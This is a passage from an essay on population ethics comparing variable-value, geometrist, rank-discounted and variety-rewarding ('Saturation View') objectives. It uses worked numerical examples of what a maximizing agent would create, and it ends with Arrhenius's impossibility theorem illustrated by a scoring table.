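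The simplest version multiplies average welfare by *f*(*N*), where *N* is the population and *f* rises ever more slowly. Setting *f*(*N*) = *N* would give the total rule, and a constant *f* would give the average rule. If *f* starts close to *N* and then levels off, the objective behaves like the total rule for small populations and the average rule for large ones. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, calls such a rule Theory X′, after Theory X, Parfit's name for the population theory he was looking for. But Ng finds the repugnant conclusion compelling and recommends the total rule for impartial comparisons, while allowing people to be partial where their own interests are at stake.

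One suitable function is *f*(*N*) = (1 − *k*^*N*)/(1 − *k*), where *k* is a constant between 0 and 1. The first being adds 1 to *f*, the second adds *k*, the third adds *k*², and so on. With *k* = 0.99, *f* is 1.99 for two beings, about 63 for a hundred and just under 100 for a thousand, and it never reaches 100.

Parfit imagined Adam and Eve, each with a welfare of 100, deciding whether to create a hundred people at 99. Creating them would be worse under the average rule because it would lower the average, but with *k* = 0.99 it would raise the variable-value score from 199 to about 6,350.

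The same function ranks a thousand people at 100 above any population at 1, because the thousand score almost 10,000 and a population at 1 always scores below 100. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, note that a rule of this kind avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if *f* has an upper bound. Armstrong's rule in *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* multiplies average welfare by ln *N*, which has no upper bound, so it implies the conclusion. Under his rule, it would take more than 10^300 lives at 1 to outrank the thousand at 100.

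### The optimum with fixed resources

An agent that divides *R* units of resources equally among *N* beings scores *f*(*N*) × *u*(*R*/*N*). Adding 1 per cent more beings raises *f* by some percentage and cuts each being's share by about 1 per cent. At an interior solution, the percentage gain in *f* equals the percentage loss in each being's welfare:

*N* × *f*′(*N*)/*f*(*N*) = *c* × *u*′(*c*)/*u*(*c*).

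If welfare is the square root of a being's share, a 1 per cent smaller share always lowers welfare by about half of 1 per cent. The right-hand side is therefore 1/2 however much the agent has to distribute, and *R* drops out of the problem.

For the function with *k*, the condition becomes *e*^*x* = 1 + 2*x*, where *x* = −*N* × ln *k*. This holds when *x* is about 1.256, so with *k* = 0.99 the best population is about 125. For Armstrong's rule, the left-hand side is 1/ln *N*, so ln *N* is 2 and the best population is *e*², or about 7.4. In whole numbers, a population of seven scores slightly higher than a population of eight.

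The next table uses *k* = 0.99 and adds the case where welfare is the logarithm of each being's share.

| Resources | Square root: beings | Welfare each | Logarithm: beings | Welfare each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 0.89 | 31 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 8.9 | 225 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 125 | 89 | 330 | 8.0 |

With square-root beings, the agent puts all further resources into raising quality, whereas the total rule puts them all into numbers. With logarithmic beings, the agent uses extra resources to raise both quality and numbers. Armstrong's rule divides them even more evenly between the two. The best number of logarithmic beings is the square root of *R*, so 100 units support ten beings with ten units each, and 10,000 units support a hundred beings with a hundred units each. Objectives like these fit Schmidt's More of Both intuition, which the total rule violates.

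In the earlier case, where the agent has a million units and nobody gains from more than 40, the average rule gives the same score to every population from one to 25,000. A variable-value rule also breaks this tie, in favour of the largest population. With *k* = 0.99, the agent creates 25,000 square-root beings, although the last 24,000 raise the score by less than 0.005 per cent.

### A constant that someone has to choose

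The figure of 125 depends on the choice of *k*. With *k* = 0.9 the best population of square-root beings is 12, and with *k* = 0.999 it is 1,256. Armstrong's rule has no constant like *k*, but it depends on the unit of counting. The best population is about 7,400 if *N* is in thousands and 7.4 billion if *N* is in billions. The rule also gives a single being a score of zero however happy it is, because ln 1 is zero. Replacing ln *N* with ln(1 + *N*) fixes this and reduces the best population from seven to four.

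Blackorby and colleagues object that *f* attaches moral significance to absolute numbers of people. Someone has to decide which populations count as small and which as large, and they doubt that anyone can do this without considering how many people the solar system or the universe could support. The objective would then depend on what is feasible, even though it is supposed to determine which feasible outcome is best. They illustrate the family with an *f* whose values are 1, 2, 2.6 and 3 for one, two, three, and four or more people. An agent using this *f* would create three square-root beings.

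A defender can point out that a critical level is also a number someone has to choose. But people can at least picture a life at a proposed critical level and ask whether adding it would be good. It is hard to think of a similar test for whether additional lives should start to add less value at a population of a hundred or a hundred billion.

Once *f* has levelled off, even an enormous number of extra people adds almost no value. With *k* = 0.99, a thousand people at welfare level 50.01 rank above a trillion at 50. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, proposes that no value should become vanishingly small at the margin. Any bounded *f* violates this principle, so a defender of Hurka's view has to deny it, at least for total welfare.

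### Fitting *f* to particular judgments

Another way to choose *f* is to require the right verdict in an easy case. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) consider adding one person who is very well off by present standards, such as a professor in a rich country, which surely does not make the world worse. They also assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future, so the professor's welfare is below the average for everyone who ever lives. If that average is *γ* times the professor's welfare, adding the professor lowers the average by a fraction of about (1 − 1/*γ*)/*N*, and *f* has to rise by at least the same fraction to compensate.

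The first candidate is *f*(*N*) = *N*^*α*, with *α* between 0 and 1. *α* must then be at least 1 − 1/*γ*. If people on average live three times as well as the professor (*γ* = 3), *α* must be at least 0.67. At that value, about 32 million people with a welfare of 0.1 rank above a thousand people with a welfare of 100.

With this *f*, a maximizer also chooses an extreme population size. For square-root beings, the agent's score is √*R* × *N*^(*α* − 1/2), so it creates as many beings as it can if *α* is 0.67, as it would under the total rule, and only one if *α* is 0.4.

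A bounded *f* does not avoid the problem. Suppose 10 trillion people ever live, and their average welfare is 100 times that of some life whose addition seems clearly harmless. Adding that life lowers the average, so for the addition not to make things worse, *f* must still be rising almost in proportion to the population at 10 trillion. Since *f* rises more slowly as the population grows, it must have risen at least as steeply at every smaller population. So 10 trillion lives at any positive level rank above 10 billion lives 90 times as good. Spears and Stefánsson give 100 instead of 90, which is slightly more than their inequality supports.

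The strength of the argument depends on its forecast. If the average life is just 10 per cent better than the professor's, *α* can be as low as 0.09, and it would take about 10^36 people at 0.1 to outrank a thousand at 100. A defender could also accept that adding the professor makes a wonderful world slightly worse. Hurka accepts something similar, according to Sider, who reports that Hurka finds it acceptable for a below-average life worth living to lower a world's value. Still, a variable-value view offers much less than it seemed to for anyone who hoped to avoid both Z and the average rule's implication that adding good lives can make a world worse.

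### Small minds and used-up numbers

Giving less weight to additional lives strongly disfavors small minds when nobody else exists. In the earlier choice between ten people at 50 and a thousand small animals at 0.6, the total rule ranks the animals higher. With *k* = 0.99, the people score 478 and the animals score only 60, which adding more such animals could not raise. The giant mind, at 700, still ranks first.

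*Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* quotes a version of the repugnant conclusion from Parfit's 2016 paper, in which a vast number of the earliest sentient animals, with lives just worth living, is better than many humans living the best human lives. A bounded *f* blocks this conclusion when each population is the whole world and there are enough humans.

An actual agent would be adding to a world that already contains animals. Suppose a million animals with a welfare of zero exist regardless of what the agent does. They already bring *f* so close to its limit that the remaining gap is negligible, so the agent behaves like an average-welfare maximizer with the same background population. It prefers the thousand animals to the ten people, and with 100 units to divide among square-root beings, it creates a million of these beings instead of the 125 it would create in an empty world.

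Tarsney and Thomas cannot give a single background size that is large enough for this to happen under every variable-value view, because for any given population size, some choices of *f* stay close to *N*. Such an *f* lets population size matter more, but it also resembles the total rule up to larger populations.

The agent's choice therefore depends on whom it counts. Even if it leaves out animals, so many humans have already lived that a larger population adds almost no value in itself when *k* is 0.99. If it includes distant aliens, it has to know how well they live. If it ignores everyone it cannot affect, it can work against itself, as an average-welfare maximizer can.

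Giving each species its own *f* would fit Hurka's analogy with endangered animals, and adding ants would no longer reduce the value of adding more humans. But the agent could then raise its score by designing new species, because the first members of each would be especially valuable.

### When lives are bad

Multiplying by *f* dampens misery as well as happiness. If a thousand people each have a welfare of −10 and *k* = 0.99, the population's score is about −1,000. Adding another thousand people at −9 raises the average to −9.5 and barely changes *f*, so the score rises to about −950. As under the average rule, the agent would rather create these people than leave the population unchanged.

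Hurka later suggested a restricted version, which Blackorby and colleagues describe. It uses the dampened score when average welfare is positive and total welfare when it is not. In the example, creating the extra people would lower the score from −10,000 to −19,000, so the agent does not create them.

The restriction does not help while the average stays positive. With a thousand people already at 100, adding ten people at −50 leaves a score of about 9,850, while adding 10,000 people at 1 leaves 1,000, so an agent that must add one of these groups adds the miserable one. Bossert and colleagues prove that a broad class of variable-value rules cannot avoid the repugnant conclusion without ranking some addition of bad lives above some addition of good ones. The proof assumes that any fixed group's effect on the ranking fades when enough equally well-off people join the group.

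### Sider's ranking from the top

The philosopher James Hudson argued that every compromise between the total and average rules fails in a simple case, in which someone creates a hermit whose life is worth living and who never affects anyone. On the average rule and on Hurka's view, whether creating the hermit is right depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, just as the parent's choice depended on Euclid.

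Sider replied with a compromise called geometrism. It ranks lives with zero or positive welfare from best to worst and multiplies their welfare by 1, *k*, *k*² and so on, where *k* is between 0 and 1. It ranks negative lives from worst to least bad, weights them in the same way, and adds the two sums. The score for *N* equally happy people is their average welfare times (1 − *k*^*N*)/(1 − *k*). This multiplier stays below 1/(1 − *k*) however large *N* is, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow.

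Adding a life worth living always raises the geometrist score, so creating the hermit cannot be a loss, whatever the Egyptians' welfare. If the hermit comes fifth in the list, the hermit's welfare replaces a lower figure in fifth place and everyone below moves down one place. Each of those places now holds a figure at least as high as before, and the new last place also adds to the score.

The weights favour whoever is already best off. With *k* = 0.99, the 101st person's welfare counts about 37 per cent as much as the first person's, so an agent would take two units of welfare from the 101st to give one to the first. The objective can also favour making equal people unequal. With *k* = 0.9, two people at 10 score 19, while one at 19 and one at 0.5 score 19.45, although total welfare is lower in the second case.

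If the agent divides 100 units among beings whose welfare is the square root of their share, geometrism with *k* = 0.99 gives the best-off being about two units and each later being 2 per cent less than the one before. This division scores about 71, compared with 64 for 125 equally well-off beings. No population size is best, because each additional being raises the score slightly. The agent therefore creates a few well-off beings and then an endless series of ever poorer ones, and the five-hundredth has a welfare of less than 0.01.

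Sider doesn't endorse geometrism, partly because of its extreme results for distributive justice. Its treatment of suffering seems at least as bad. With *k* = 0.99, a hundred people at 100 score about 6,340, and adding any number of people at −50 lowers the score by less than 5,000. The agent would therefore choose a world with a hundred happy people and a trillion miserable ones over an empty world.

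Sider also points out that the Egyptians matter again when someone creates two hermits. Suppose the choice is between a pair with welfare levels of 10 and 4 and a pair with levels of 8 and 6.5. With *k* = 0.99, the second pair scores higher if nobody else has ever lived, 14.4 to 14.0. If a hundred Egyptians lived at 7, they rank between the hermits in either pair and reduce the weight of the worse-off one. The first pair then adds more value, 11.4 against 10.4.

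### Rank-discounting from the bottom

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, reverse the order, listing everyone from worst off to best off. Their rank-discounted utilitarianism weights people in that order by *β*, *β*² and so on, where *β* is between 0 and 1. Before weighting, the rule applies a function to each person's welfare, which can express further concern for the worse off, and it can subtract a critical-level parameter. Lives at a given level have a bounded total effect, good or bad, however many there are. With a parameter of 10 and *β* = 0.99, no number of lives at 9.99 scores below −1, while a single life at −90 scores −99. The rule therefore avoids the reversal that Thornley found under the critical-level rule.

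When everyone has the same welfare and the parameter is zero, the rule again equals average welfare times (1 − *β*^*N*)/(1 − *β*), up to a constant factor. It also favours equal sharing, so with *β* = 0.99 the best population size for square-root beings is 125.

Asheim and Zuber derive the optimum for beings who need a fixed amount of consumption to reach zero welfare. For one family of functions, they show that there is a single best population, which is smaller than under the critical-level rule. Suppose that subsistence takes one unit and a being with *c* units contributes 1 − 1/*c* before weighting. With 100 units and no rank-discounting, the best population is 50, with two units each. With *β* = 0.99, it is 44, with about 2.3 units each. The gap widens as resources grow. With 10,000 units, the best population is 5,000 without rank-discounting, still with two units each, and 455 with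 rank-discounting, with 22 units each.

The rule also partly answers the objection about remote populations. An agent can ignore unaffected beings who are worse off than everyone in the options it is comparing. A million animals at zero would not change its preference for ten people at 50 over a thousand animals at 0.6. Better-off beings still matter, because adding anyone below them lowers their weight. If a thousand people live at 100, adding one person at 1 lowers the score when *β* is 0.99. Asheim and Zuber reply that adding people with low positive welfare may increase inequality, which many critics already count against mere addition.

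In *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, Asheim and Zuber present the rule as a way to avoid two tyrannies, one in which a single worst-off person decides every comparison and one in which enough better-off people always prevail. How well it avoids both depends on *β* and the size of the population. With *β* = 0.99 and a million animals at the bottom of the list, the weight on the next being is less than 10^−4,000, so even a tiny benefit to the worst-off animal would outweigh creating ten excellent human lives.

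A *β* much closer to 1 removes that problem for populations of this size, and Spears and Stefánsson argue that the rule needs such a *β* anyway. About 182 million people alive today are better off than the professor in their example, and adding the professor lowers the weight on all of them. Even if those people are only 0.01 per cent better off, *β* must be above 0.99999995 for the addition not to count as a loss. At that value, a population of little more than a million people with a welfare of 0.01 each ranks above one of a hundred people with 100 each, and an agent with 100 units would create about 25 million square-root beings with a welfare of 0.002 each.

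## Objectives that reward variety among lives

Variable-value rules give an extra life less weight when many others exist, even if that life is nothing like the others. The philosopher William MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, has proposed an objective that gives lives or experiences less weight only when they resemble others. MacAskill intends it to solve what he calls the monoculture problem, and it also offers another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

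### Copies of the best life

In *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ widely in personality, interests and accomplishments. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two principles that most theories include imply that Homogeneity is better. Pareto holds that one outcome is better than another with the same people if it is better for some of them and worse for none. Anonymity holds that two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at each welfare level.

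Suppose Variety contains three people, at welfare levels 90, 95 and 100. Raising the first two to 100, while everyone keeps their own way of life, is an improvement by Pareto. Homogeneity also has three people at 100, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as this improved world, and therefore better than Variety.

The total, average and critical-level rules all rank Homogeneity higher because they depend only on welfare levels. Homogeneity has a total of 300 against 285 and an average of 100 against 95. With a critical level of 10, it scores 270 against 255. Variable-value rules also rank it higher.

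An agent that could run minds as computer programs could copy them exactly. With fixed resources, the total and critical-level rules would then select copies of whichever mind scored highest per unit of resources. The average rule would select the mind with the highest welfare, and adding equally happy copies would not lower the average. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether several kinds of mind might be equally efficient. They might, but these rules would then rank a mixture and a monoculture equally.

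Another reader objected that people surrounded by copies of themselves would have worse relationships, and so less welfare. If so, the agent would copy whole communities rather than a single person. Endless copies of an improved Earth seem less objectionable than endless copies of one person, so how serious the monoculture problem is depends partly on what makes a life go well.

None of these rules gives any weight to how much lives differ, so it is an unconstrained variable in Russell's sense. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill cites Yudkowsky's example of a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks a dislike of repetition, and that replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time.

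This is edge instantiation only if variety matters apart from its effects on welfare. MacAskill argues that few people would choose to relive their single best moment forever, even if they could never get bored, and that variety across lives may matter for the same reason. In an EA Forum comment, Paolo Lammens doubts that anyone can really imagine never getting bored, and argues that the welfare figures already include whatever people gain from variety.

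Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone worse off and benefits nobody. This objection doesn't rule out creating happy people, so it assumes less than Narveson's view that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. MacAskill replies that calling Variety better is a claim about the pattern of value in the world, and that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people.

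*The Reified Referent*, an essay defending Thornley's objection, describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. Either one has a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal, or both have the meal. All these experiences are equally good. The essay denies that the first arrangement can be better when nobody notices the variety. But it acknowledges that equality raises a similar puzzle, since two people in sealed rooms with welfare levels of 2 and 10 would not notice the inequality either.

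### Lighting up a map of experiences

The Saturation View treats kinds of experience as points in a space, with similar kinds close together. The position of each kind depends on what the experience is like, not on its welfare level. MacAskill compares the space to a colour wheel under an array of small lights.

An experience with positive welfare adds intensity at its own point and at nearby points, in proportion to its welfare. A function φ then converts the intensity at each point into illumination. This function is concave, so each further unit of intensity adds less illumination than the last, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. Bad experiences form a separate map in the same way. If *C* is the most value that a point can contribute, and *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience there, the score is

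∫ *C* × φ(*I*⁺) − ∫ *C* × φ(*I*⁻),

where each integral adds up the whole space. The total value available is finite, and no single kind of experience can illuminate all of it.

The same formula could score whole lives instead of experiences. MacAskill leans towards experiences, because scoring lives would favour people with very unusual lives over worse-off people whose lives resemble many others.

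### The nine-cell model

MacAskill illustrates the view with nine kinds of being in a three-by-three grid. Beings of the eight outer kinds have a welfare of at least 0.01, or at most −0.01, and beings of the central kind are closer to zero. An outer being divides its welfare equally among its own cell and every adjacent cell, including diagonal ones. A central being affects only the central cell. The function φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1) converts intensity into illumination, so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5 and 3 gives 0.75.

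In the draft's example, one corner kind has a total welfare of 8, which adds an intensity of 2 to each of four cells. A neighbouring kind, in the middle of a side, has a total of 6, which adds 1 to each of six cells, including those four. Four cells then have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, for a positive score of 4. Another corner kind has a total of −4, which adds 1 to each of four cells on the negative map. This lowers the score by 2, so the world scores 2.

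The next table divides 600 units of welfare in different ways.

| Kinds of being | Score | Limit as welfare grows |
|---|---|---|
| Central kind only | 0.998 | 1 |
| One corner kind | 3.97 | 4 |
| One side kind | 5.94 | 6 |
| All eight outer kinds equally | 8.85 | 9 |

Any monoculture scores below 6, however large and happy, while a varied world can approach 9. Variety matters much less when there is little welfare to divide. With 0.6 units instead of 600, a single side kind scores 0.545 and an equal mixture of the outer kinds scores 0.558. At that scale, the rule is close to the total rule.

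### How the mere-addition argument breaks

In the nine-cell version of Parfit's argument, A contains 10^49 beings of each outer kind, all with a welfare of 10. In the next world, each of them is slightly better off, and there are also 10^100 beings of the central kind with a welfare of 0.001. This raises the score only slightly, because A's score was already close to 9.

The levelling step would then bring everyone to a welfare of just over 0.001. But the outer kinds do not exist at that level, so everyone would have to become a central being, and the score would fall below 1. The levelling step therefore fails on this view, as it did on Parfit's perfectionism, and no world of only central beings can rank above A.

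MacAskill keeps restricted versions of the addition and levelling premises, which apply only when every existing being stays the same kind. According to the draft, the nine-cell model satisfies both, but it violates the levelling premise. Suppose a million beings of one corner kind have a welfare of 1, and one being of the opposite corner kind has a welfare of 10. Lowering that being to 5 and raising the million to 1.1 increases total welfare and reduces inequality without changing anyone's kind. Yet the score falls from 6.14 to 5.67, because the million already illuminate their cells almost completely, so their gain adds little. The model still blocks the route to Z, but defenders of the view must give up more of the levelling premise than MacAskill suggests.

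This example also undermines one of MacAskill's replies to a reader. The reader worried that the view would give extra resources to one tycoon, because the tycoon's kind of life was new, rather than share them among a billion people with fairly good lives. MacAskill accepted that this could happen, but said that inequality is never good if variety is held fixed. In the example above, inequality raises the score even though the kinds of being stay the same.

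### How much room barely good experiences have

The argument works only if barely good beings cannot spread across the grid, an assumption MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement. In its general form, the assumption is that worlds containing only barely good experiences have a lower maximum score than worlds containing only better ones.

Without a restriction like this, the repugnant conclusion returns, as a commenter on LessWrong pointed out. Suppose beings of each outer kind could also have a welfare of 0.001. Then 600,000 such beings, spread equally over the eight kinds, would have the same total welfare of 600 units as the varied world in the table, and the same score of 8.85. A larger population of them would score higher.

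MacAskill's first defence is that the space represents only variety worth having, so moral judgment should determine the size of each region. Anyone who finds Z repugnant already thinks its variety is worth little. MacAskill adds that a future with only barely good experiences would lack anything truly wonderful, which is a reason to give such experiences a small region even without appealing to the repugnant conclusion.

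Lammens calls the assumption an ad hoc patch. That seems too harsh if the aim is a consistent theory that fits people's judgments, since Blackorby and colleagues likewise chose a positive critical level to avoid Z. But if the map's dimensions come from judgments about Z, the map is not independent evidence that those judgments are right.

The second defence is meant to give an independent reason. Barely good welfare levels occupy a very narrow range, so they should contain little of the possible variety. But on MacAskill's own account, welfare is not part of an experience's kind, so the narrow range doesn't limit how many kinds can have barely good examples.

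MacAskill also suggests that creative insight, appreciation of the sublime and orgasm have no barely good forms, whereas riding a bicycle can be only just enjoyable. This is more relevant, but a few human examples cannot support a claim about all possible minds, so they don't rule out Lammens's view that barely good lives might be more varied than excellent ones.

People whose lives are barely worth living, because their joys only just outweigh their agonies, could also have every kind of wonderful experience. MacAskill accepts that if the view scores experiences, it implies a version of the repugnant conclusion with these lives, but he does not find that version repugnant. In the nine-cell model, such a world scores highest if its joys are varied and its agonies are all of one kind. With enough people, the joys score almost 9 and agonies of a single corner kind subtract almost 4, so the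 total approaches 5. Excellent lives of one corner kind score less than 4, however many there are.

Even with confinement, the view ranks only some excellent populations above Z. In the nine-cell model, a single being in a corner cell with welfare 1 scores 0.8, which is less than the 0.83 scored by 5,000 beings in the central cell with welfare 0.001 each.

The same problem could affect much larger populations. MacAskill wants the view to match the total rule in ordinary circumstances, and suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to bring one kind halfway to its limit. On that scale, Parfit's ten billion excellent lives would have about 10^−26 of the value available from a single excellent kind. Some Z would rank above them unless the total value available from all barely good experiences were even smaller. The more closely the view follows the total rule for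 ordinary populations, the harder it is to avoid ranking some Z above them.

### What a maximizer would create

Suppose an agent can create experiences in two separate regions, each with a score of *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the welfare there. One unit of resources produces one unit of welfare in the first region but only a hundredth of a unit in the second. A total-welfare maximizer with 999 units of resources would put everything into the first region. An agent following the Saturation View would put 99 units into the first region and 900 into the second, for a total score of 1.89, but total welfare would fall from 999 to 108.

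The agent ignores the second region until the first has nine units. After that, it puts most of its additional resources into the region where they produce less welfare. It could therefore use most of its resources on kinds of experience that take a lot of them to create.

The objective also favours a mixture of species. In the earlier example, 1,000 units could support ten people at 50, a thousand small animals at 0.6 or one giant mind at 700. If these are three different corner kinds, each option scores just under 4. A mix of five people and 500 animals, if they are opposite corner kinds, scores 6.9. So the agent would neither replace all the people with animals nor use everything for the giant mind.

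The agent would have to create very strange beings to approach the maximum. In the published replies, MacAskill says that even a joyful and diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of possible value if all its lives were of human origin or inspiration. The agent would therefore look for good experiences that only insects, machines or alien-like minds could have.

The agent would also create barely good beings if nothing else could illuminate their region. In the nine-cell model, the outer kinds already illuminate the centre, so barely good beings add little. MacAskill thinks that in the full space each experience should illuminate only a tiny area. Most barely good regions would then stay dark unless the agent created beings in them.

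People might also lose the connected lives they value. If the view scores experiences, the agent could produce the experience of falling in love in a mind that existed only for that moment. It would need to create whole lives only for experiences that brief minds could not have.

Once every region is well lit, further resources add little to the score. In the two-region example, raising the supply from 999 to 10,899 units increases the score only from 1.89 to 1.99. A maximizer would still take the extra resources, but it would have little reason to gamble for them. In the nine-cell model, an agent with a guaranteed score of 8.85 would reject any gamble with less than a 98 per cent chance of success if failure left an empty world.

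MacAskill gives the function an upper limit, rather than using a logarithm, because he thinks there is only so much valuable experience to be had. A logarithm would also give diminishing returns, but it would bring back the repugnant conclusion. If φ(*x*) were ln(1 + *x*), about 1.7 × 10^19 central beings, each with welfare of 0.001, would match the varied world with 600 units of welfare.

### Copies, near-copies and the measure of similarity

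One reader with an identical twin asked whether having such a similar life made him less valuable. On MacAskill's view, the second of two blissful copies adds almost as much value as the first. Suppose φ is *n*/(*n* + 10^12), where *n* is the number of equally happy copies. The second copy then adds about two parts in a trillion less than the first. After a trillion copies, the next one adds a quarter as much as the first, and after 99 trillion, the next one adds a ten-thousandth as much.

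MacAskill contrasts this with the idea that identical experiences are a single experience. On that idea, an exact copy adds nothing, but changing the shade of an object in the background gives the copy its full value. An agent could then fill the universe with blissful experiences that differed only in such details. The Saturation View avoids this unless its measure of similarity gives such details too much weight, in which case the agent could again produce variety just by changing them.

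Other readers asked how finely the space should distinguish lives. If the distinctions are broad, one rich life that includes friendship, scholarship and art might cover most of the important parts of the space, and the agent could copy that life almost without loss. If they are very fine, the agent would have to collect endless combinations of interests and circumstances. MacAskill leaves the measure open and says that, for now, it may be just a mathematical structure that gives plausible results.

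The most diverse mixture of species can depend on how their similarity is scored. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, study a family of diversity indices that account for this similarity. If a pond has two very similar frog species and one newt species in equal numbers, two-thirds of the animals are frogs, so the most diverse mixture should contain more newts. Leinster and Meckes prove that, for given similarity scores, the same mixture is best however much weight an index gives to rare species, though it may leave some species out.

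For example, suppose two kinds of mind have nothing in common and a third is equally similar to both. If that similarity is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the third kind makes up one-seventh of the most diverse population. If it is 0.6, the most diverse population contains none of the third kind. An agent maximizing such an index might eliminate humans because it rated them slightly too similar to two other kinds of mind. The Saturation View counts welfare as well as proportions, but it also gives less value to beings who resemble others already in the population.

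The Cosmos Institute, in *Optimization and its Discontents*, objects that no theorist can draw such a map in advance, because people discover which lives are worth living partly by trying them. A powerful maximizer with a fixed map will fill the regions its designers considered valuable and ignore good kinds of life they left out.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, discounts redundancy without a map of all possible experiences. Eigenism weights each being's welfare by how much of a particular agent's or community's identity that being carries, and divides the weight for shared information among the beings who carry it. Suppose a thousand people at welfare 100 share an identity, one-fifth of which is generic knowledge that any newcomer would also have. Adding strangers at welfare 1 who have nothing else in common with the community lowers its score from 100 towards about 80, however many are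 added.

This avoids Z, but it resembles the average rule. If one being could carry the community's entire identity and had a welfare of 1,000, it would score ten times as high as the original thousand people.

### Saturated bliss and one new pleasure

One reader argued that the view leads to a worse repugnant conclusion. If enough people have already lived in perfect bliss, giving the same bliss to any number of others could matter less than letting one person eat the world's first M&M.

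Suppose that in the nine-cell model one corner kind already has a million units of welfare. Adding any amount of further bliss of that kind raises the score by less than 0.00002. Adding one being of the opposite corner kind, with a welfare of only 0.01, raises it by about 0.0075, more than 400 times as much.

MacAskill's published replies do not address this case directly, but his reply about inequality comes close. He says there that if variety has value of its own, it will sometimes outweigh a better distribution of welfare, just as great art might. The draft also allows for functions that stay almost linear until a region is nearly full, such as *x*/(1 + *x*^10)^(1/10). At *x* = 0.5, another copy still adds 99.9 per cent as much as the first, but at *x* = 2 it adds only 0.05 per cent as much. Such a function therefore only postpones the problem.

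The value of helping someone can also depend on distant strangers. Tobias Häberli objects that an extra deeply happy life could have almost no value because enough similar people live elsewhere. MacAskill answers that only similar experiences affect each other's value. If two populations have dissimilar experiences, their scores add, so a vast number of past insects need not affect the value of new human lives. This improves on the average rule, but an agent would still have to know whether distant aliens had experiences like ours.

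### Very bad worlds

Suffering also saturates if the view treats good and bad experiences alike. Suppose one corner kind has a million units of suffering. Adding any amount of the same suffering lowers the score by less than 0.00002. Adding one good being with welfare 0.01, from a corner kind that is otherwise absent, raises the score by about 0.01, so the agent would accept unlimited additional torture to create that being.

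MacAskill calls this the cheap suffering problem and considers the view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. A very high limit on badness would confine the problem to worlds with astronomical numbers of similar victims. But as Häberli points out, torture is no less bad for its victim because others have suffered in the same way.

An objective could instead let suffering add up without limit while capping the total value of good experiences. An agent with this objective might give up an almost certain utopia to avoid a tiny chance of vast suffering. It would also prefer a world of enormous suffering to one with far more people living blissful lives, if that second world also contained enough lives slightly worse than neutral.

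MacAskill argues that any objective with a limit on badness faces a similar problem if the agent maximizes expected value, because added suffering counts for very little near the limit. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. An agent can arrange to add one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it is full. If the full universe is close enough to the limit, the arrangement raises expected value. This shows that other bounded objectives share the difficulty, but it does not make the arrangement more acceptable.

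Some readers also denied that many different tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about this, and replies that the view could treat all bad experiences as one kind, so that different tortures would be no worse than identical ones. But all suffering would then count towards the same limit, so enough pain among distant aliens would make every kind of pain on Earth matter less.

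## Why no population objective is free of unwelcome extremes

Each alternative to the total rule avoids some of its extremes but has others. An average-welfare maximizer may create a single being, a critical-level maximizer may prevent the births of contented ants, and an agent that rewards variety may accept more suffering of a familiar kind. Yudkowsky expects the same of objectives in general, because forbidding one extreme tends to lead to another. He bases this prediction on examples, but for rankings of populations, proofs show that no ranking can meet certain modest-looking conditions together.

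### Four conditions that conflict

Arrhenius proved several impossibility theorems of this kind. The second has four conditions, each of which holds other things equal:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Dominance Addition: making all existing people better off while adding people whose lives are worth living does not make an outcome worse.
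- Inequality Aversion: take any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest. If enough other people are at the lowest level, moving everyone to the middle level gives an outcome that is at least as good.
- Quality: some population of equally excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.

An invented example shows how they conflict. Original has 1,000 people at welfare 100. In Enlarged, the same people are at 101 and a million others are at 1. Levelled and Raised each have as many people as Enlarged, with everyone at 2 in Levelled and at 3 in Raised. Suppose that Original is excellent enough to satisfy Quality and that lives at 3 are barely worth living.

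Original is then at least as good as Raised, by Quality, and Raised is better than Levelled, by Egalitarian Dominance. Levelled is at least as good as Enlarged, by Inequality Aversion. (If a million newcomers are too few for this, Inequality Aversion guarantees that some larger number is enough.) Original is therefore better than Enlarged. But Dominance Addition implies that Enlarged is not worse than Original, so no transitive ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

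Parfit's argument had a gap because a series of "not worse" steps can lead to something worse. This proof has only one such step, and the other three comparisons contradict it directly. Someone can avoid the contradiction by holding that Levelled and Enlarged are incomparable, but that means rejecting Inequality Aversion.

The next table scores the four populations under rules from earlier sections. The last two rows use *k* = 0.99.

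| Objective | Original | Enlarged | Levelled | Raised | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 1,101,000 | 2,002,000 | 3,003,000 | Quality |
| Average | 100 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level of 10 | 90,000 | −8,909,000 | −8,008,000 | −7,007,000 | Dominance Addition |
| Variable value | 10,000 | 110 | 200 | 300 | Dominance Addition |
| Geometrism | 10,000 | 10,100 | 200 | 300 | Inequality Aversion |

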